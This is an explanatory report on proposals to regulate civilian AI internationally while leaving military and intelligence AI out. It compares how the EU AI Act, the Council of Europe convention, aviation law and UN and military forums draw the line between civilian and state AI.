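# International governance of civilian AI, with military and intelligence uses left out

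## Why some proposals regulate civilian AI first

International governance of AI means the agreements, organisations and shared rules through which states try to manage AI risks that none of them can manage alone. Some proposals would regulate only civilian AI, leaving the systems that armed forces and intelligence services build for themselves to other agreements, or to none. The fullest such proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a report by twelve authors at universities, research institutes and Microsoft. It proposes that states found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify whether each state regulates its AI firms to an agreed standard. The report defines civilian AI as all AI except state AI, which is AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

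### Frontier AI, compute and dual use

The proposal focuses on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. A single such model can write code, pass professional examinations and work in many languages. Its developers cannot always predict what else it can do, and they discover some abilities only after training.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and specialised chips supply most of it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. More compute and more data have reliably produced more capable models. Regulators take a particular interest in compute because chips are physical objects that two companies cannot both hold at once, while algorithms and data are much easier to copy. Compute still gives regulators only limited control, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed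 to reach a given level of ability. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than training it, so although few organisations can create a frontier model, a great many could use one if they obtained it.

Dual use means that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. Trager and colleagues mention drug-design software that turned out to have unexpectedly dangerous capabilities after small changes. They also point out that a security firm may legitimately use AI to search for weaknesses in software, while an attacker who runs the same search with the same program is misusing it.

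Rules that stop at a national border do little against such risks. A company in one country can put a model online, and people everywhere can use it the same day. A trained model is a digital file, so a thief can copy it exactly onto an ordinary drive. Someone who designs a toxic chemical with AI's help can release it on another continent. When Trager and colleagues wrote, developers were concentrated in a few places. Of the machine learning systems that one survey counted as significant in 2022, the United States produced 16, the United Kingdom eight and China three. Trager and colleagues still thought separate national rules would fall short, partly because technical knowledge was spreading and partly because states compete. A government that expects light regulation to give its firms an edge has a reason to regulate lightly, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same.

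An international regime has three main parts: standards that set out what developers or governments must do, monitoring that establishes whether they do it, and enforcement that penalizes them if they don't. Civil aviation has all three. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its own airlines, but it leaves punishment to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have similar policies, and few countries can afford to lose access to those markets.

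### The three reasons

Trager and colleagues argue that civilian AI can be regulated first, but they do not treat military AI as the smaller danger. They say regulating it is also urgent and want states to pursue this in parallel.

Trager and colleagues' first reason for starting with civilian AI is that private firms lead AI development. Nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes, but companies built the overwhelming majority of the most advanced AI models in 2022, and their share had grown over the previous decade. By the estimates that Trager and colleagues cite, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI that year and the US government about $3 billion. They cautioned that private firms dominated "at least for now", but they expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector. If they were right, rules for companies would catch those risks earliest.

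Supporters of these proposals also thought civilian regulation was feasible. In 2023 the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom were debating domestic rules. Britain was preparing a global summit on AI safety, and the UN Secretary-General was convening an advisory board. Companies also had reasons to cooperate. One set of rules costs them less to follow than a different set in every market, and one bad accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against nuclear power.

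Since 2023, domestic regulation has proved feasible in some places, but an international agreement that binds the leading AI state now looks harder to reach. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, EU obligations for the providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California enacted a safety and transparency law for large developers the following month. In the same year, however, the US federal government revoked an earlier, more cautious executive order on AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse a declaration that 60 countries signed at a summit in Paris. Trager and colleagues thought that states could settle the structure of the new regime within six months of a summit, but three years later the IAIO is still a proposal.

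Their remaining reason is that arms control is slow, difficult and often unsuccessful. They would welcome an AI agency with authority over both civilian and military uses, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate. But they expect that to take prolonged effort and see no reason for civilian rules to wait for it. The report makes this argument in one brief paragraph, citing two books on nuclear weapons. The argument is persuasive about timing, but it does not show that civilian rules would achieve much without military ones. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the report, Trager, Kreps and Harack justify the exclusion more simply, saying they expect military and intelligence systems "to require a distinct regulatory approach".

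Trager and colleagues hope that regulating civilian AI would narrow the gap left by exempting military uses. Armed forces build on civilian technology and supply chains, so safer civilian products should make military products somewhat safer. Civilian safety rules might also become the standard by which people judge military systems. And regulators who have learned to monitor AI companies could adapt their techniques for military use. This last hope is the most realistic, because any military agreement would need such techniques and somebody has to develop them first. The other two depend on goodwill, since exempt armed forces would not have to follow the civilian rules.

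### Private and government spending since 2022

The figures of $47 billion and $3 billion are out of date, and both amounts have since grown. Stanford HAI put US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, six times the 2022 amount. The largest technology companies spend even more on buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Not all of this spending is for AI. Capital spending is also not the same as private investment, so the two cannot be combined in one series, but both have risen.

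Recorded government spending grew more slowly. Stanford HAI counts about $5.9 billion in US federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI in 2024. The same method gives about $4 billion for 2022, somewhat more than the older estimate that Trager and colleagues used. Grants made up most of the 2024 total, and the main funders were the health department and the National Science Foundation. Contracts and similar agreements came to only $810 million, and the Defense Department accounted for 74 per cent of that, or about $600 million.

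That count is probably low for defence because it draws on public procurement records, which are a poor guide to secret programmes. The Pentagon's budget requests are much larger. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported that the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy for the 2026 fiscal year, the first time it had given them a dedicated budget line. Aerial drones accounted for $9.4 billion of that.

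In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. That is nearly as much as US firms invested in AI in 2022. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes the $46 billion as part of a multi-year effort. The plan favours government-owned computing centres in the United States and abroad, but also includes some sites that contractors would own and run, and portable units for use in the field. The Pentagon also requested $53.6 billion for drones and drone defences, and $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are secret.

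Congress may never grant the $46 billion, which is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass separately from the regular defence budget. Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June (Novelly, *'A terrible risk'*, 2026). In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said that the package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The Senate's bill would keep part of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget, including money for missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

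More generally, funding is lagging behind political ambition. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, describes two presidential directives of June 2026 that ordered the government, and the national security agencies in particular, to adopt AI faster. The emergency budget request that followed had no dedicated funding for the necessary software. Lackey acknowledges having an interest in a larger budget, as Lackey's firm sells such software to the Pentagon.

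On this evidence, private firms still lead by a wide margin in the United States. Even if Congress funded the full $46 billion, that would be about a sixteenth of what four companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in one year. According to Stanford HAI, private owners also hold most of the world's large-scale AI compute. A regime that covered only companies would therefore still cover most frontier development.

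But the qualifier "for now" matters more than it did in 2023. A state could build dangerous systems without outspending the private sector. It would need enough compute of its own to train or adapt a frontier model, and $46 billion would buy a great deal of compute. If armed forces come to own computing centres of that size, a civilian regulator will no longer be able to see some of the work that it could once assume took place in companies.

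American figures also don't show who directs AI work in other countries. Stanford HAI counted 85 publicly owned or joint public-private AI supercomputers in China by 2025, compared with 41 in North America. When a state and a company own a machine together, comparing private and public budgets cannot show which of them directs the work. Ownership is an imperfect guide in the United States too, because government agencies can rent computing power from commercial cloud services. Stanford HAI also notes that the companies behind Stargate, a data-centre venture that plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, chose to announce it at the White House.

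### The case for starting with military AI

Trager and colleagues concede much of the case for starting with military AI. They accept that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, that military rivalry can be far more severe than competition between firms, and that states under such pressure take great risks. Their example is the first nuclear test, in 1945, which went ahead even though some of the scientists involved believed there was a small chance it would ignite the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. They add that states behind in a technological race may have the strongest incentive to neglect safety. If all this is right, a civilian regime would restrain the more cautious developers while exempting the more reckless ones.

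Private companies' lead in AI spending is a good reason to regulate them, but a much weaker reason to leave out military uses, because the worst harm may come from someone other than those who pay for development. Even if a company trains a model under strict supervision, an armed force can then connect it to weapons or use it to plan cyberattacks.

Supporters of the civilian-first approach argue that no agreement covering both civilian and military AI is ready to sign, so states may be choosing between civilian rules within a few years and several more years with no international rules at all. They say an agreement on military AI protects nobody if the major powers refuse to join it, and that in the meantime a civilian model could help someone make a biological weapon.

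Trager and colleagues base their case for regulating civilian AI first on two disputed predictions: that the most serious dangers will emerge in companies before they emerge in military programmes, and that agreement on civilian AI will make agreement on military AI easier. If secret state programmes reach dangerous capabilities first, or if governments sign a civilian agreement and go no further, regulating civilian AI first would leave the larger problem unaddressed.

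The value of a civilian regime depends on the answers to four questions. Where is the line between civilian and state AI, when so much of the technology serves both? Why would states accept limits on their own companies while their rivals' armed forces are exempt? Which chips, models, people and rules would cross the line in practice? Could a regime with such a large exemption prevent a catastrophe?

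## Ways to define civilian AI

A treaty can distinguish civilian AI from state AI by who built a system, under whose authority, for what purpose, who uses it, or where it runs. For most weapons, all five criteria give the same classification. For example, an arms maker builds a tank to an army's order, and soldiers drive it from an army base. For general-purpose AI, the criteria often give different classifications, and a government can then choose the one that suits it.

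Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model on its own initiative in a commercial data centre. It sells access through its ordinary cloud service to a bank for detecting fraud, a police force for searching its case files, and an army logistics office for forecasting demand for spare parts. An intelligence agency also wants a version for analysing intercepted messages. The company's engineers follow the agency's instructions to fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. They do this inside the agency's secure computing centre, where the agency then runs the result.

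### The builder and the authority behind it

The simplest rule covers AI that private firms build and exempts AI that state bodies build. Every version of a company's model would then count as civilian, even one that an intelligence agency runs. The rule would miss a model that a state laboratory builds for hospitals or schools. A government could also evade the rule easily by putting a company's engineers on the public payroll, where they could continue the same work outside the regime. The rule may not make clear whether a project is covered if a state and a company own it together.

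Civilian AI can also be defined by who directed the work, regardless of who employed the engineers. Trager and colleagues take this approach, and their definition excludes only AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes. Both conditions must hold, so a model that a government builds for its health service is civilian, as is a commercial model that an army buys off the shelf. A targeting system that a contractor builds to a defence ministry's order is state AI, even though the builder is a private firm. This definition fits the way armed forces obtain technology better than the builder test does.

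A treaty would have to specify when a government's authority becomes "direct". In order of increasing involvement, a government can subsidise a laboratory, buy its products, commission changes to them, write the specification for a new model and supervise the work, or run the laboratory itself.

The meaning of "built" is just as uncertain. If fine-tuning counts as building, the intelligence agency's version is state AI and the original model remains civilian. If it doesn't, both are civilian, because the company trained the original on its own initiative. The first reading is more natural. The Council of Europe's official commentary on its AI convention (2024) lists fine-tuning among the activities involved in developing a system.

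A state could exploit the authority test by signing a contract before training starts. Suppose the intelligence agency commissions the original training run for its own purposes, takes the first copy, and lets the company sell the rest. A definition based only on a model's origin would then exempt even the bank's copy. One contract, which might well be secret, would remove a frontier training run from the regime's oversight.

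### Two tests in one proposal

Trager and colleagues also describe the distinction between civilian and military AI differently in their introduction, where they write that it rests on the "application context of the technology". That wording is about how people use a system, while the definition is about how the system was created.

The model used by the army logistics office is civilian by origin, because the company built it for the open market, but military by application. Conversely, a weather model that a defence ministry builds to plan operations and later gives to the civil forecasting service is state AI by origin and civilian by application. The police force's use of the model is hard to classify by application, because the same passage contrasts civilian AI with "state/military AI", and the police belong to the state but not to the military.

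The two wordings differ most in how they apply to training. An inspector can ask who ordered a training run on the day it starts, but the application context of a general-purpose model is still unknown then, because the model has no users yet and may later have millions. A regime that aims to catch dangerous models early therefore cannot rely on application context alone. It cannot rely on origin alone either, because origin does not distinguish a bank from an army when both use the same product.

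### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes civilian AI from military and national security AI by purpose. Under *Article 2*, paragraph 3, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended other parts of the article in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph.

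The word "exclusively" limits when sellers can claim the exemption. A company that offers one system to both a police force and an intelligence agency must comply with the Act, because the system has a purpose outside the exemption. The phrase "in so far" makes the exemption depend on each use, so the intelligence agency's own use stays exempt even though the seller must comply.

*Recital 24*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, covers systems with both military and civilian uses. If somebody uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies and that user must make sure the system complies. If a company sells a system for both purposes from the start, the company must make sure it complies, though armed forces may still use it for military ends without following the Act. The Act also does not apply when armed forces use a purely civilian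 product for defence, with or without modifying it. The words "in so far" in *Article 2* suggest that this last rule exempts only the military use and not the whole product, which is unclear from the recital alone.

The company in the example therefore has to comply when it sells to the bank and the police. The army office's use of the product for forecasting is probably exempt, but the company had to bring the product up to the civilian standard anyway. The agency's fine-tuned version is exempt as long as nobody uses it for anything else.

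The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that purpose or use determines whether the AI Act applies, regardless of the kind of body involved. Under the guidelines, the Act covers ordinary policing and EU agencies such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, but not a private firm when an intelligence agency hires it to identify people by their faces in real time.

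*Recital 24* also gives the governments' reasons: the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force, and national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The first reason applies to the EU but not to a treaty among sovereign states, which can cover whatever its members agree to.

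Critics say the exemption's boundaries are unclear. The Commission's original draft exempted only systems "exclusively developed or used for military purposes". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, objected that neither the draft nor the EU treaty articles on foreign and security policy define military purposes, and that the articles refer only to decisions and operations with military or defence implications (ECNL, 2022). The final Act added defence and national security purposes without defining any of the three. If an army office uses a model to forecast demand for tank parts, that is presumably a defence purpose. It is much less clear whether using the same model to answer questions about staff pensions would be one.

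The line between national security and ordinary public security, which Plixavra Vogiatzoglou examines in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), is even harder to draw. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. EU law describes public security in much the same terms. The court separates them by how serious and immediate a threat is, but a company cannot know that when it puts a product on sale. Police counter-terrorism work could count as either.

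A government that wanted to escape the Act could therefore describe ordinary work as national security. Civil society groups expect this to happen in border control, and Verfassungsblog cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent for governments invoking national security to avoid EU oversight. But the court has ruled that road safety and the running of the courts are not national security, and that claiming a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a government from EU law. In 2020 it held that the national security exception in EU law covered only government activity with no private party involved. The AI Act's exemption extends to private firms, so a future ruling might narrow it.

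Verfassungsblog also argues that a company selling for both public and national security will need at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. It adds that building systems solely for exempt customers may not be profitable. The first claim seems overstated, because the Act allows an intelligence agency to buy the compliant version. A company needs a second version only if the agency wants something that the civilian rules would prevent. But if separate systems are not profitable, armed forces will mostly buy products that meet civilian rules.

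Timing is a bigger weakness. *Article 2* also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. When a military system crosses into civilian use, the Act applies from then on, but the system's developers may have finished training it years earlier. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how developers gathered the data or what assumptions they built in. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards. Those standards may well make a system reliable for soldiers, but they do not give a civilian regulator the records needed to check it for anyone else.

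The Act's military exemption mentions only AI "systems", while its research exemptions mention "AI systems or AI models". A model is the trained core, and a system is the product built from it. Read literally, the military exemption would not cover a company that sold a bare general-purpose model only to armed forces. Governments would probably answer that the Act leaves their national security powers untouched anyway. A treaty on frontier AI would have to settle whether a military exemption covers models, because models are its main subject.

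### National security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and handles national security and defence in separate clauses.

Under Article 3(2), a state may choose whether to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, whoever carries them out. If it does not, the activities must still respect international law, including human rights treaties, and the state's own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention and gives states no such choice.

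"Related to" is looser than the EU's "exclusively for", since much police, border and telecommunications work relates to national security in some way. The Council of Europe's commentary says that the exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity protects national security. It says the convention still covers dual-use systems to the extent that their makers intend them for other purposes, and regular police work unless national security is at stake. But the commentary also says that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so a government could read the clause more broadly.

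The convention covers the police force's use of the company's model and exempts the army office's use. It lets each state decide whether to cover the intelligence agency's use. States must address the risks of the bank's use, either by applying the convention's principles to private firms or by taking "other appropriate measures".

That freedom over private firms came out of a dispute in the negotiations. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, took part as observers, as did the European Union. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave the private sector out. With defence also excluded, the treaty would have covered civilian government departments but not the companies building frontier AI, which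 is nearly the opposite of the regime that Trager and colleagues propose. Of the first ten signatories, only Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private firms in full.

Much less is known about who wanted the security exemptions. The European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the AI Act. But Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the published documents from ten plenary sessions do not show each state's position, and the drafting group met in confidence.

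The official reason for the defence exemption is that the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the Council's scope. The drafters copied the statute's wording, and the European Commission (2025) gave the same explanation when it presented the convention to EU governments. The statute does not mention national security, so it cannot explain the exemption in Article 3(2), which was a political choice.

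Babická and Giacomin, who work for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, object to both clauses. They call the national security clause a "blanket exemption" and contrast it with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually asks whether a restriction on a right in the name of national security is lawful, necessary and proportionate. An exemption excludes a whole class of activity without applying that test. On defence, they argue that the statute also gives the Council of Europe authority over human rights, and that the European Convention on Human Rights applies in wartime, since it contains rules for suspending some rights during a war. They add that technologies often start in armed forces and later gain civilian uses.

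The argument about defence is convincing for human rights law. Other human rights treaties still bind the exempt agencies, so in practice the exemption removes only the new AI-specific duties, such as risk management. The loss would be greater for a regime concerned with catastrophic accidents, because no older law sets safety rules for training frontier models.

The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

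### The user, and the law of civil and state aircraft

Aviation law has distinguished civil from state activity for eighty years, mainly by who uses the aircraft and in what service. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization, applies only to civil aircraft. Its Article 3 treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. The manufacturer doesn't matter, so a Boeing 737 carrying tourists is a civil aircraft, while the P-8, a patrol aircraft that Boeing developed from the 737 for the US Navy, is a state aircraft.

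The Chicago Convention counts policing as a state use, while both European texts treat ordinary policing as civilian. Its list of state uses does not mention intelligence services. An AI treaty that copied this list would exempt the police but might not exempt a civilian intelligence agency. States would presumably write a new list, but police and border agencies are large customers for AI, so including or exempting them would greatly change what the regime covered.

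The exemption in Article 3 comes with conditions. A state aircraft may not fly over or land in another country without that country's permission. Governments must also have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they make rules for their state aircraft. This duty has no measurable standard, and each government writes its own rules, but it still legally obliges the exempt side to consider civilian safety. The military exemption in the AI Act includes no such duty. A similar clause for AI might require armed forces to guard their trained models against theft, or to test automated hacking tools for the risk that they spread into civilian networks.

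The user test suits aircraft better than AI. An aircraft makes one flight at a time, and other countries can usually see it and ask what it is doing. A single AI model can serve a bank and an army at the same time from the same servers, and outsiders cannot tell the two uses apart.

Contractors are the other difficulty. If only the user's identity matters, a private firm that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence agency is a civilian user, and the regime covers its work. If contractors count as part of the state, a government can exempt almost any company by hiring it. It could also exempt a civilian research institute by placing it under the defence ministry. Some governments would instead have a reason to present military work as civilian, for instance to keep buying imported chips.

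### Where the system runs

Under a location test, the regime would cover commercial data centres and exempt military bases and classified networks. Data centres are buildings full of chips that use a lot of power, so inspectors can count them without judging anyone's intentions. They can also tell whether a system is covered as soon as training begins.

Defining civilian AI by where the computing takes place can give strange results. An army logistics office that uses a company's ordinary cloud service would be doing civilian work, while a university team that used a defence ministry's supercomputer to study proteins would be doing exempt work. A government could also exempt a training run by moving the chips onto a military base, or by declaring one hall of a commercial data centre classified. The contractor-owned sites in the Pentagon's computing plan could reasonably count as either civilian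 or exempt. A fixed list of exempt sites would help, but other states would want some way to check what happens there.

### One model under every test

The tests classify the company's model as follows. "Covered" means that the civilian regime applies.

| Test | Original training run | Bank | Police force | Army logistics office | Version fine-tuned for the intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
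| Builder | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| State authority, in the definition by Trager and colleagues | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt if fine-tuning counts as building |
| Application context, in their introduction | No answer | Covered | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt |
| Purpose, in the EU AI Act | Exempt until release | Covered | Covered | Use probably exempt, but the seller must comply | Exempt |
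| Purpose, in the Council of Europe convention | Exempt until release, unless testing could affect rights | Covered, by means each state chooses | Covered unless national security is at stake | Exempt | Each state may exempt it |
| User, exempting armed forces and intelligence services | No answer | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| User, on the Chicago Convention's list | No answer | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Not on the list |
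| Location | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

Only the bank gets the same result under every test. The army office's use of AI may or may not count as civilian, depending on whether the test is based on the model's origin or on how the office uses it.

For frontier AI, the column on the original training run matters most. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it, so no single application reveals them. Yet most existing law regulates applications. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A civilian regime that borrowed its definition from such laws would begin to apply after the most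 important decisions had been made.

The builder, authority and location tests can classify a training run while it is under way. Authority is the hardest of the three to escape by moving staff or chips, provided that the treaty says how much state direction the test requires. Purpose works better for sorting uses afterwards. A workable definition would probably combine authority and purpose. The regime would cover every large training run except those that a government directs for its own military or intelligence use. It would also cover any model with civilian customers, whatever its origin, as the AI Act does for mixed systems. Armed forces could then use covered models without having to report what they used them for. Only models that a state trains and keeps for its own military or intelligence use would be exempt, and these may include some of the most dangerous ones.

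Even a careful definition needs someone to apply it. In the EU, a government that interprets national security too broadly may eventually have to defend its interpretation before the Court of Justice. A global regime would have no such court unless its founding treaty created one. Without one, each government would decide for itself which of its projects were exempt.

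## Separate international forums for civilian and military AI

Governments have no agreed definition of civilian AI, but they already discuss civilian and military AI in separate forums. The main UN bodies on AI do not cover military uses, while military AI has its own resolutions, summits and expert groups. Almost none of these forums can make binding rules, but they still matter to a civilian regime because they show which governments will discuss which subjects, and which subjects no forum covers.

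### The United Nations and the "non-military domain"

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, set a precedent in March 2024 with resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general, whose preamble limits the subject to "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". The resolution calls for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The United States led the drafting, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. A Chinese-led resolution that July, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, had the same limit.

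The Assembly did not define the phrase, and "domain" could refer to who builds a system, who uses it or what it is for. Because the resolution only makes recommendations, no government has had to decide which meaning applies. The same passage of the preamble lists the stages of a system's life, from "pre-design" through development and testing to decommissioning. The resolution therefore covers earlier stages than the EU AI Act, which mostly does not apply to systems until they are close to market.

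In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Its resolution 79/325, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), sets out how each should work and limits both to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Each year they write a report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the evidence for a danger but cannot tell governments which law to pass. The UN's climate science panel works under a similar rule. The AI panel first met in March 2026 and issued a preliminary report in July.

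The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva that summer, is a meeting for all UN members in which companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. Participants can compare national rules and look for common ground, but they cannot impose obligations, so the Geneva meeting produced discussion and a timetable. According to *Governing AI in Geneva*, an account by the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, the next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host a separate AI summit the following month.

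Pax Christi also gives an example of how the non-military limit can be awkward. Participants in Geneva discussed how the World Food Programme uses AI and satellite images to detect food crises early, and saw demonstrations of self-driving vehicles for aid work in disaster areas. Pax Christi points out that the same combination of technologies is making weapons more automated. A forum limited to non-military AI has a mandate to examine the aid vehicles but not armed versions of them.

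### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body outside the UN that China had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua; the United States is not one of them.

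WAICO is still being set up. In early November, China became the first state to ratify the agreement establishing it, and Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reported Russia's acceptance later that month.

According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI and global AI governance. RCC, an association of communications authorities mostly from former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

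Chinese officials emphasise practical help. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, describe three priorities for WAICO: training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. They call WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and report that membership will not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development.

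These official accounts summarise the founding agreement without reproducing its text. None mentions military AI, so it is unclear whether the agreement excludes it. They also do not mention any power to inspect companies, certify governments or penalise members.

Even if the agreement contains no military exclusion, that would probably make little difference, because an international organisation has only the powers its members give it, and one that deals in training, technical standards and open-source software has no way to supervise an army. For the same reason, WAICO is a poor substitute for the IAIO that Trager and colleagues propose, despite the similar name. The IAIO would constrain how members regulate their companies, while WAICO's founders promise no unnecessary constraints. The United States, whose firms build many of the most capable models, is also not a member of WAICO.

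WAICO has some support from the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the founding events, as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

### The military forums

Talks on military AI have gone on for longer than those on civilian AI and are more scattered. Only one forum is part of a binding treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans particular weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2016 its parties set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Any state can attend the group's meetings, but only the treaty's 128 parties take part in decisions, which require consensus.

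According to Just Security's survey of these talks, *AI in the Military Domain*, the group was due to finish a set of elements for a possible agreement in September 2026. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, on 16–20 November, then had to decide whether to extend the group's mandate and what the mandate should cover. Because decisions require consensus, any one party could block a stronger mandate. Even a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI, including software that analyses intelligence, plans operations or manages supplies.

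The Netherlands started a broader series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in Spain in February 2026. Kenya will host a fourth in April 2027. The summits bring governments together with companies and researchers and cover all military AI. They are open to every state except Russia, which the organisers have not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

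REAIM documents do not bind the governments that endorse them. China still declined to sign the blueprint at the Seoul summit, which shows that a major power can reject even a voluntary text. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates the blueprint's force, since a non-binding text cannot ban anything.

The United States promoted its own statement, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. States that endorse it agree that armed forces should use AI ethically and keep its use in operations within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The declaration creates no new legal duties. Its firmest line, that military use of AI "must be in compliance with applicable international law", restates an existing obligation. Just Security reports that the declaration had gained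 considerable support among like-minded governments before the United States suspended work on it.

All these efforts began outside the General Assembly, started by individual states or organisations (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Assembly took up military AI as a whole in 2024, when it asked the Secretary-General in resolution 79/239 to collect governments' views and write a report. In resolution 80/58 of December 2025, it called an informal exchange on that report, which took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchange as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

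Most states in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a negotiating body that any UN member can join. Some suggested it should start with narrow subjects such as confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to make rivals less suspicious of each other. The Assembly's disarmament committee met in October, before the November conference on autonomous weapons. Governments that wanted a new process therefore had to choose between launching one that might duplicate the expert group's work and waiting for a decision in November that might lead to nothing.

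The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva, runs the newest forum. It opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026, and in October the centre launched the forum on military AI for participants from "every relevant sector". ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) calls it the first international forum for the key players, although REAIM came earlier. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, was vague about what the forum would do. A related project will produce voluntary guidelines for companies, and another will study how armed groups use AI.

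Geiss also said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. That is unusually wide backing for work on military AI, though funding research commits a government to very little.

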